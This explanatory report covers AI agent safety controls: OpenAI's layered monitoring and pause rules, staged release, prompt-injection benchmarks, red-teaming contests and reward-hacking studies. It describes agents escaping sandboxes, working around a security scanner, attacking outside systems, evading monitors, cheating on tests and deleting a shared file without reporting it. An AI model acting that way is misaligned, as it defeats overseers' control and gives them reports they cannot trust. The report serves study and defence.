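Having a large model study every step of every task would be expensive, so OpenAI monitors its research systems in layers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. When a classifier detects something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators, which check the tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

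By October, the system had four automated layers before a case reached a person, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). As with auto mode's two stages, the later layers can't catch a case that the first one misses. OpenAI also audits its internal traffic, which may catch some of those cases.

The response to an alert depends on where the agent is running. The table includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3.

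| Setting | What happens | Who decides what to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model used by OpenAI's staff | The session pauses | The user, who can let it continue after a false alarm |
| Training and tests | The system pages the safety, security and research teams | Those teams |
| Astra in ChatGPT or Codex | The task pauses | The user, after reviewing the action |
| Astra in other companies' software | The task stops | Nobody, because the stop is automatic |

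Users who approve nearly every permission prompt may also dismiss these alerts. But an alert that appears rarely and describes a specific problem is more likely to get their attention.

A whole-task monitor usually acts later than an action check, because it needs several steps to detect a pattern. In the shop, it might not flag anything until the third payment, when $540 has already gone. It would have been little use to PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. Such a monitor is most useful when an agent spends hours working towards something harmful, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

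Monitoring also depends on how well the agent's reasoning can be understood. Many of the July agents wrote in their reasoning that a target was out of scope, which made their intentions easy to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But because its reasoning reveals less, the developer has to rely more on the agent behaving well.

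### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI developed its trajectory monitor after problems with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to the model and monitored their use.

The model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published its work. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

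In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it worked around the scanner in several steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself. It told the user in its comments that it was trying to get past the scanner, so a monitor could have detected this just by reading them.

OpenAI paused access and made four kinds of changes:

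1. It turned the incidents into new tests, so that it could check whether a revised model would do the same things again.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because the model had been losing track of them during long tasks.
3. It added the trajectory monitor, which can pause a session and alert the user.
4. It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

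OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had not observed any serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no figures for actions caught, actions missed or false alarms. It designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, so the test is better evidence that they fixed known problems than that they would catch new ones. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, which makes a strict before-and-after comparison difficult.

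The severity ratings may also be a little low. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop in its computing environment. It did no harm because it timed out, and any damage would have been confined to that environment, but a rating based on what the command could have done might have been higher.

OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had deliberately left the new safeguards off in the tests involved. The company had learned to monitor long tasks when its staff used a model, but had not extended that monitoring to the tests it ran before anyone used one.

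### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI first paused research-cluster work in which advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, and moved safety research to the new, more secure environments first.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. This training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and it is how the July agents had learned some of their bad habits. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were also still paused on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

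The new security rules require stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes. Riskier work has two layers of network limits, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so that breaking through one should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also removed or restricted shared services like the one the July agents used as a message board.

OpenAI now monitors all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding something worrying. If the alert is of the most serious kind, the teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

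Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause. This rule may matter more than the speed, because the staff who handled the June 27 alert let the test continue.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Monitoring would therefore use about a sixth of the combined total (20 units out of 120), and a smaller share of a cluster that also runs unmonitored work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this share as a fifth of a computing cluster. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers.

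The large training run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, despite the new controls, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI had designed its network limits so that one compromised system would not open a route to the internet. A configuration error is a different kind of failure, and extra layers help against it only if the same error doesn't affect them all.

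By October 23, OpenAI had resumed this training and the internal use of its most advanced models, and had barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is much better for OpenAI to discover these gaps by attacking its own systems than to learn of them from another company's security team, but the findings suggest that more may remain.

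### Promises and working controls

In August, OpenAI described some measures as finished, some as under way and others as goals. Several had moved forward by late November:

| Measure | Status in August | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping frontier training off the internet | Under way | In place |
| Monitoring agents that use tools | Required for training and tests of the most capable models | Also covers customers' use of Astra |
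| Stopping research work quickly | Tools in development | In place |
| Stopping work without waiting for a person | A long-term goal for severe problems | In place when monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet |
| Written safety documentation before training continues | Not yet announced | A goal, with a framework in preparation |

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a tool of the same name that connects to every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the tool fails, the output stops. The alert and the decision can each take up to half an hour, so people still account for much of the possible delay.

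Automatic stops avoid that delay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the safeguards OpenAI described on November 18, mentions one that acts when a model in training reaches the internet. This is a good case to automate because a model in an offline environment should never be online. It is harder to decide whether a long series of permitted steps adds up to sabotage, and a false alarm could interrupt an expensive training run.

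The documentation is further from completion. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation, an "aspirational north star" for this documentation.

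In August, OpenAI also promised to specify when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. Clear escalation rules might have helped in July. Responders had found the message board while tracing the June 27 alert, but the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the board. OpenAI also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires at each level of dangerous capability.

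Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can confirm that the company released Astra, but not that Control Room works in 35 seconds.

### Staged release as a procedure

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can pause or reverse between steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. The shop could apply the same idea to its refund agent:

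1. Set entry criteria. Before anyone uses the agent, the shop checks that the payment limit works, that it is logging every step and that a named employee can switch the agent off.
2. Start with a few users. The agent handles only employees' orders, then those of a few hundred customers who have agreed to try it.
3. Review incidents. Someone investigates every bad refund and every near miss, and adds each one to the tests.
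4. Widen on conditions agreed in advance. For example, the shop might require 300 refunds in a row with no serious error.
5. Roll back when something goes wrong. The shop returns to the previous version or sends all refunds to staff until it has fixed the problem.

An entry criterion only works if failing it has consequences, so it is not enough for a developer to run an evaluation and record the score. Astra, for example, had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it.

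A release stage can limit what the agent does as well as who uses it. OpenAI released Astra widely but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It planned to give people doing defensive work access after that. The shop could let its agent answer every customer's questions but issue refunds to only a few hundred of them.

Incident reviews should include harm that a control prevented. During internal use at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action before it did any damage, but the attempt still showed how the agent behaves. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding bait that invited the agent to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried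 to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Because OpenAI had trained Astra with the July incident in mind, this result is better evidence that Astra would avoid repeating that incident than that it would avoid a failure no one had anticipated.

The condition for widening needs some arithmetic. If 1% of the agent's refunds were seriously wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 300 good ones in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 clean refunds can't rule out an error rate of 1%. More generally, after *n* clean tasks the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. If the next stage has *k* times as many tasks, the shop should be prepared for up to

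(3/*n*) × *kn* = 3*k* errors

Expanding from 300 refunds to 3,000 makes *k* equal to 10, so the shop might face 30 serious errors, which would cost $2,400 at $80 each. Going straight to 30,000 refunds could bring 300 errors and cost $24,000. The size of the jump therefore matters more than the length of the trial, if the trial went perfectly and the new customers resemble the old ones. Employees are unlikely to try to cheat their own shop, so a clean staff trial shows little about how the agent will handle strangers who might try to cheat it.

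Rolling back has limits too. The shop can restore the previous version of the agent in minutes, but it can't recall the emails that the new one sent. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its long-horizon model had published on GitHub, but several competitors on the benchmark had already seen the method, and a series of record-breaking entries later used it.

### How auto mode spread

Auto mode went from a preview to a default in about five months. Anthropic published some evidence before each step, but the evidence did not always match the new users:

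| Date in 2026 | Who got it | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| March | Team customers who turned on a research preview | Error rates from Anthropic's own tests, published the same month |
| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | A tester study, outside attack tests and data from real sessions, published August 7 |
| Late October | Default in most Claude apps on the same three plans | The August results, which cover only Claude Code |

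The August step has the best support. Anthropic spent several months collecting the data and published it a week before the change. That gave outsiders little time to repeat a study of 1,053 people, and Anthropic ran or commissioned the research itself. But critics had specific claims to examine, and users could switch back. People who had already chosen a different default might see a prompt asking whether they wanted to change it.

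Anthropic's standard was that auto mode be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is reasonable for average users but low, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands. It is less reassuring for the careful minority, who also got the new default unless they had set their own.

When it announced the October step, Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but it gave no separate results for the other apps and noted that the August data was specific to Claude Code. Programmers usually work with version control and can undo a bad edit, but someone using an agent for office work may be unable to take back a message sent to the wrong client. The classifier may work just as well for office work, but the coding results don't show whether it does.

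Anthropic moved more slowly with large organisations. In August, it planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise and API customers within about a month. On October 22, it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them. So by November, auto mode was the default in most Claude apps for individuals and small teams, but at least some large organisations were still waiting for it. Large organisations have administrators who can study a change in advance, while a person with a Pro subscription usually has to do that alone.

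In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, which he checked against Anthropic's documentation in November, Soldani (2026) advises organisations to first decide which permission mode each group of users gets by default and who may change it. His general rule is to "adopt the capability at the pace at which you can evidence its output". By that rule, the August widening was defensible, but the October one was slightly early.

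### Early users as test subjects

One objection to staged release is that it turns early users into test subjects. They use the agent before its developer knows how it behaves, and they bear some of the harm when it fails.

How serious this is depends on what they agreed to. A customer who turned on the March preview had a warning and a choice. Someone whose sessions switched to auto mode in August received a notice, which is weaker than consent because many people dismiss notices without reading them. An employee may know the risks well but feel unable to refuse.

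Outsiders have no choice, and keeping the first stage small doesn't necessarily protect them. OpenAI's long-horizon model was available only inside the company, yet its work ended up in a public competition, where the other competitors probably gained from it. But in another case, agents attacked Hugging Face during tests that came before any release.

OpenAI replies that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so some problems will appear only when people use a model. Its own case partly supports this, since the existing tests missed the misbehaviour. But the model published its work on GitHub during an internal evaluation, which suggests that longer tests in a better sandbox could have found at least some of the problems without involving users. OpenAI admits that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss what a long-running model does, and a developer can fix that by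 paying for longer tests.

Better tests would still miss some problems, because real users make vague requests and connect the agent to systems the developer has never seen. If only real use can reveal these problems, releasing the agent to everyone at once would expose all users to them before the developer finds them.

The objection is therefore more persuasive as a criticism of how a trial is run than as a reason not to run one. The shop can tell its first few hundred customers that they are dealing with a new automated system, give them an easy way to reach a person, and correct any wrong refusal at its own cost. It can also protect people outside the trial by denying the agent access to their orders.

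Controls should be strictest at the start, when the developer knows least about the agent. When OpenAI restored access to the long-horizon model, it began with a deliberately cautious monitor and later adjusted it to interrupt people less. In its July tests, by contrast, OpenAI turned safeguards off to measure what a model could do. A developer that needs such a test can still run a monitor that alerts staff without blocking the model, which would not affect the measurement.

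## Testing agents and their guardrails

Before the shop lets more customers use its refund agent, it can run the agent on made-up cases and count what goes wrong. It can measure how often the agent misbehaves without an attack, how often an attacker can make it misbehave, or how much a guardrail lowers either rate. Each of these needs a separate test. An agent that ignores every planted instruction may still refund the wrong order on its own, and if few attacks succeed against a guarded agent, the model might have resisted them even without the guardrail.

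### How a test works

The shop could build a test from the case of the broken grinder:

| Part | In the refund test |
|---|---|
| Task | A simulated customer asks for her money back on an $80 grinder, and her account also holds a $640 espresso machine |
| Environment | A copy of the order database and payment system, with fake money, which the shop resets before each run |
| Hidden record | A log of every payment, in a place where the agent can't read or change it |
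| Scoring | A program looks in the log for one $80 payment for the grinder and nothing else |
| Useful work | The share of customers who received the refund they were owed |

In this form, the test measures unprompted misbehaviour. To measure attack success, the shop would plant an instruction in something the agent reads and check whether the agent carried it out. To measure a guardrail's effect, it would run the same cases with and without the guardrail. *StepGuard* (2026) does this by putting a guard model between the agent's proposed call and the tool, then recording both successful attacks and completed tasks.

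The record of an agent's actions has to be kept separately from the agent because agents don't reliably report what they did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through cybersecurity tests, and all five took banned shortcuts. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

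To cover safety and useful work in a single figure, Dantas and colleagues favour the safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without breaking a rule / all tasks

In one study, a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guardrail blocked one unsafe route, the agents often found another. Nobody has replicated this study, but it is a good reason to distrust a guardrail when the only result reported is how many unsafe actions it blocked.

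### AgentDojo

Much of the research on prompt injection uses the design of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark on which Progent and FIDES did well. *AgentDojo* simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, and includes 97 ordinary tasks for an agent and 27 goals for an attacker. One task is to book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and one attacker's goal is to have the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris.

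The benchmark pairs every task with every attacker goal from the same environment. The banking environment has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases, and the four environments together have 629. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that a later version has 949 cases, with all the additions in the workspace environment.

Ordinary code does the scoring by comparing the state of the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three figures:

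- benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
- utility under attack, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- attack success rate, the share of cases in which it does what the attacker wanted

The agent can also fail at both the user's task and the attacker's, so the last two figures needn't add up to 100%.

In 2024, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and in 8% when a detector screened for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. A low attack success rate can therefore result from low capability, which is another reason to report how many legitimate tasks the agent completes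 alongside it.

### Harder versions in 2026

AgentDojo's tasks are short and predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. A defence can therefore do well by holding the agent to its first plan, but this would work poorly for an agent whose work depends on what it finds. The simulated web pages and emails also contain few instructions that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, so a defence loses little by making the agent ignore every instruction in them.

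AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The average task takes about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues tested ten defences, and nearly all of them either let too many attacks through or stopped too much legitimate work. CaMeL, which makes its plan from the user's request alone, lost much of its usefulness. So did Progent, because accurate permissions are harder to write for a larger set of tools. Two filters left the agent able to complete almost nothing.

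These results show that CaMeL hinders agents more on open-ended work than AgentDojo suggested, but not that its protection is weaker than its designers said.

Security benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Terminal-Bench, a popular set of command-line tasks with no attacks in it, had two major new versions in July and August 2026. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) therefore turns existing attack-free benchmarks into injection tests. Its software analyzes an ordinary run, finds text that an outsider could have written, and generates goals for an attacker who controls that text.

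Testing for injection requires deciding what counts as an attack. A job applicant may exaggerate her expertise, but she has no authority to state that the personnel department has approved her, so only the second claim counts as an injection. By the same rule, a customer who lies to a shop's agent about a broken grinder is committing ordinary fraud, while one who writes that the manager has approved a $640 refund is attempting an injection. The shop needs different controls for the two, and an injection benchmark doesn't measure how well the agent handles fraud.

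Wang and colleagues applied MetaPI to personal-assistant, customer-service and command-line tasks, using several current model families. None of the defences they tested, including CaMeL, consistently combined strong security with strong task performance.

### Misbehaviour with no attacker

Tests of unprompted misbehaviour often look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task while defeating its purpose. The company Gray Swan, which tests AI systems, launched a public record of such tests on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated. These are some of the results:

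| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

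The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The order of neighbouring models is much less certain, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average also doesn't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in particular scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in each. A company would want to know which kind it was buying, because it could probably avoid using the first kind in the one situation where it cheats.

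The ranking changes when there is an attacker. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, although they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that chose a model by either score alone could easily pick the wrong one.

### Catching the cheating

Cheating is harder to score than an injection because nobody has written down in advance what the agent might do wrong. AISI uses a language model to read each trajectory and checks it against examples that people have identified by hand. Since this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case its tool found, and also warns that it may have missed some.

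Audits may miss a lot of cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and audited every run individually. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. The two audits covered different runs, so some of the difference may reflect how often the models actually cheated. Still, an unaudited benchmark score could overstate what a model can do.

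*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into its tasks and uses software, rather than a judge, to detect when an agent uses them. This gives a dependable count of how often agents use those shortcuts, but it would miss any others they invent.

Test results also depend on whether agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of each other's work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Testing each agent alone could therefore badly underestimate how often agents would cheat in a team. In OpenAI's July tests, agents found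 a way to talk to each other, so a developer may not know whether it is testing agents alone or as a team.

Two careful tests can rank the same models in opposite order. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol. A supply-chain attack goes after software or services that the real target depends on. Both tests ran without the usual safeguards to measure what the models attempt. The results may differ because OpenAI's training taught Astra to avoid attacks like July's but not others. AISI also had language models simulate the whole environment, which kept the test harmless but may have affected how Astra behaved.

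### The Trajectory Labs test

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it published results from a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times against every combination of model and settings. A successful attack would have, for example, leaked sensitive data or led to financial fraud. Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios.

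None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages, on the assumption that Anthropic's average for its "latest models" covers the same three:

| | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% (2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 2,160) |

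OpenAI's Auto-review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Auto mode could have stopped two attacks at most, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of them without it. This result is impressive for the models but provides very little evidence about auto mode. Measuring how well auto mode protects against injections would require attacks that often succeed against the unguarded models.

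The comparison between the two companies also calls for some caution. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, so every tested model faced attacks designed for a different model. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools, which lacked the protections in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

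### How much zero in 720 proves

If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound. For 720 attempts, that is about 0.4%.

But the runs covered only 72 different scenarios. If an attack either works every time or never works, nine of its ten runs add no information, and the effective sample size is 72. The bound is then about 4%, ten times as high. If attackers planted 1,000 instructions of this kind where a company's agents would read them, the first bound would allow for up to about 4 successes and the second for up to about 41.

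The truth probably lies somewhere between. Statisticians describe how alike the repeated runs are with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones and 1 if they always agree. Ten runs of each scenario are then worth

effective sample = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

| ρ | Effective sample | Upper bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
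| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

When every run has the same result, ρ can't be estimated. In the Codex runs, attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often in browser tasks than in text-based ones, which suggests that successes may cluster. The published percentages would be the same whether the 42 successes came from 5 scenarios that nearly always worked or from 42 that each worked once.

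Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, make the same point about choosing between agents. They compared three ways of organising an agent on 80 customer-service tasks, running each task twice. With one model, the best of the three beat the simplest by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks, but the advantage disappeared on the other 40. More runs of the first 40 could not have shown this, so a tester with a limited budget should generally spend it on new tasks.

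Small samples cause trouble even when something does go wrong. Auto mode's classifier missed 9 of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%. A standard formula for the 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is 9/52, *n* is 52 and *z* is 1.96. This gives the range of about 9% to 30% used earlier. At the bottom of that range the classifier misses one dangerous action in eleven, and at the top nearly one in three. To narrow the range to about three points either side of 17%, Anthropic would need around 600 dangerous actions. Real ones are fortunately rare, and artificial ones are easy to produce but may be easier or harder to catch.

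### Apollo Research's exercise

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, on a two-week trial of the classifier. Apollo took records of real coding sessions and inserted artificial attacks. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

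On those held-out attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12 of 100 such attacks, the new one would miss about 8. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and held-out attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set makes this a better test than most. Without it, the improvement might only have shown that the classifier had learned to recognise the examples Apollo supplied. But the announcement doesn't include the false-alarm rate before and after the change, and a classifier can always catch more attacks by blocking more of everything.

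The 7% and Trajectory Labs' zero come from tests that started at different points. Trajectory Labs' attacks had to divert the model first, which they rarely did. Apollo put the harmful action straight into the record, so the classifier alone had to catch it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything its agents would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate for ordinary work. Apollo's figure is still more useful to a developer who wants to know what happens once an attack does divert the model.

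### Attackers who adapt

Trajectory Labs' attacks were chosen before the test began and did not change during it. A real attacker can see what fails and try something else, so a defence tested only against fixed attacks may be much weaker than it looks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) measured the difference by adding an adaptive attacker to AgentDojo and AgentDyn. PIGuard, a filter designed to detect injections, stopped all of the fixed attacks on one older model, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. Progent resisted the adaptive attacks much better, probably because it limits what the agent may do and doesn't have to recognise the attack. Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user had let the content the agent read determine which action it took. For example, asking an agent to "deal with the complaints in the inbox" is riskier than asking it to refund one particular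 order.

People can be better attackers than software. In October, the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its public red teaming contest with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. In a round that ended on November 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

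Even 0.3% is not very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which reaches 50% after about 230 attempts when *p* is 0.3%. Real attempts are not independent, and only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded, so skill and persistence matter a good deal. But an attacker who finds something that works can use it again, and can share it with the other three-quarters.

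Later in August, a security researcher got past auto mode in a small set of trials, according to Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits*. This is consistent with the zero in 720, which covered 72 particular scenarios and doesn't establish a limit on what a determined attacker can achieve.

### Who pays for the test

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the companies that make them. Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test and published the results in its own product announcement. A company that commissions a test can influence which rivals and versions are compared, and it can withhold bad results. The figures may still be accurate, and Anthropic disclosed several of the test's limitations.

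Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. So far there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Nvidia's model was the easiest to break in the November contest. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test cases private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair.

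A government body such as AISI has less reason to please developers, though it may need their cooperation to test a model before release. AISI tested Astra before OpenAI released it and published an unflattering result afterwards. The most convincing evidence for a buyer would be similar results from several groups with different funders. OpenAI and AISI got different results on whether Astra misbehaves less than Sol.

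### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. Kouremetis found that the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden shortcuts and told the models that cheating meant automatic failure. A model that inferred, without such a warning, that it was being tested might also cheat less during the test and then resume cheating with real customers.

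Agents can also behave worse when they recognise a test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July largely because they had recognised that they were being tested and were trying to fool the scorer. An agent processing refunds has no scorer to fool, so the test may have caused misbehaviour that ordinary work would not.

Testing the guardrail on recorded actions, as Apollo did, avoids part of the problem because the agent isn't running and can't change its behavior for the test. But a recording can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, which is often when things go wrong.

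A cheaper option is for the shop to have employees pose as customers on the live system, alongside real customers, and complain about orders they have actually placed. The agent would see the same tools and data as on any other day, so it would have few clues that it was being tested. If it refunds the wrong order, the money goes to an employee, who can give it back.

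## The market for guardrail tools

A shop that finds a gap in its refund agent's controls doesn't have to write the missing software itself. It can download a free toolkit, send the agent's tool calls through another company's product, or rely on checks that come with its cloud service or with the agent. Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 security tools for agents on November 20, 2026, of which 42 were open source:

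| Type of tool | Number listed |
|---|---|
| Platforms that find a company's agents, monitor them and enforce policy | 23 |
| Filters for planted instructions, data leaks and unsafe output | 17 |
| Gateways and scanners for the tools that agents use | 17 |
| Attack testing and evaluation | 16 |
| Identity and permissions for agents | 16 |
| Logs and audit | 13 |

The 29 tools for testing and logging can't stop an action, so they aren't strictly guardrails, but some companies sell both in one package.

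### What each kind of product provides

Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is a free, open-source toolkit that developers build into their own systems. Toyoda and colleagues explain that developers use a special language to write checks on what a model receives, what it produces and what it tries to run. The start-up Guardrails AI offers another free toolkit. The shop could use a toolkit to enforce its $200 refund limit, but it would have to write the rule, run the software and keep it working whenever the payment system changes. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, so the shop would have nobody to claim against if the check failed.

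A gateway relays an agent's tool calls. One open-source example is agentgateway. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also relays calls, applying fixed rules to each one, and scans tool descriptions for problems. It can check tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. With a gateway, the shop could apply the same rules to a refund agent from one company and a coding agent from another, but the shop has to make sure that the important calls pass through the gateway.

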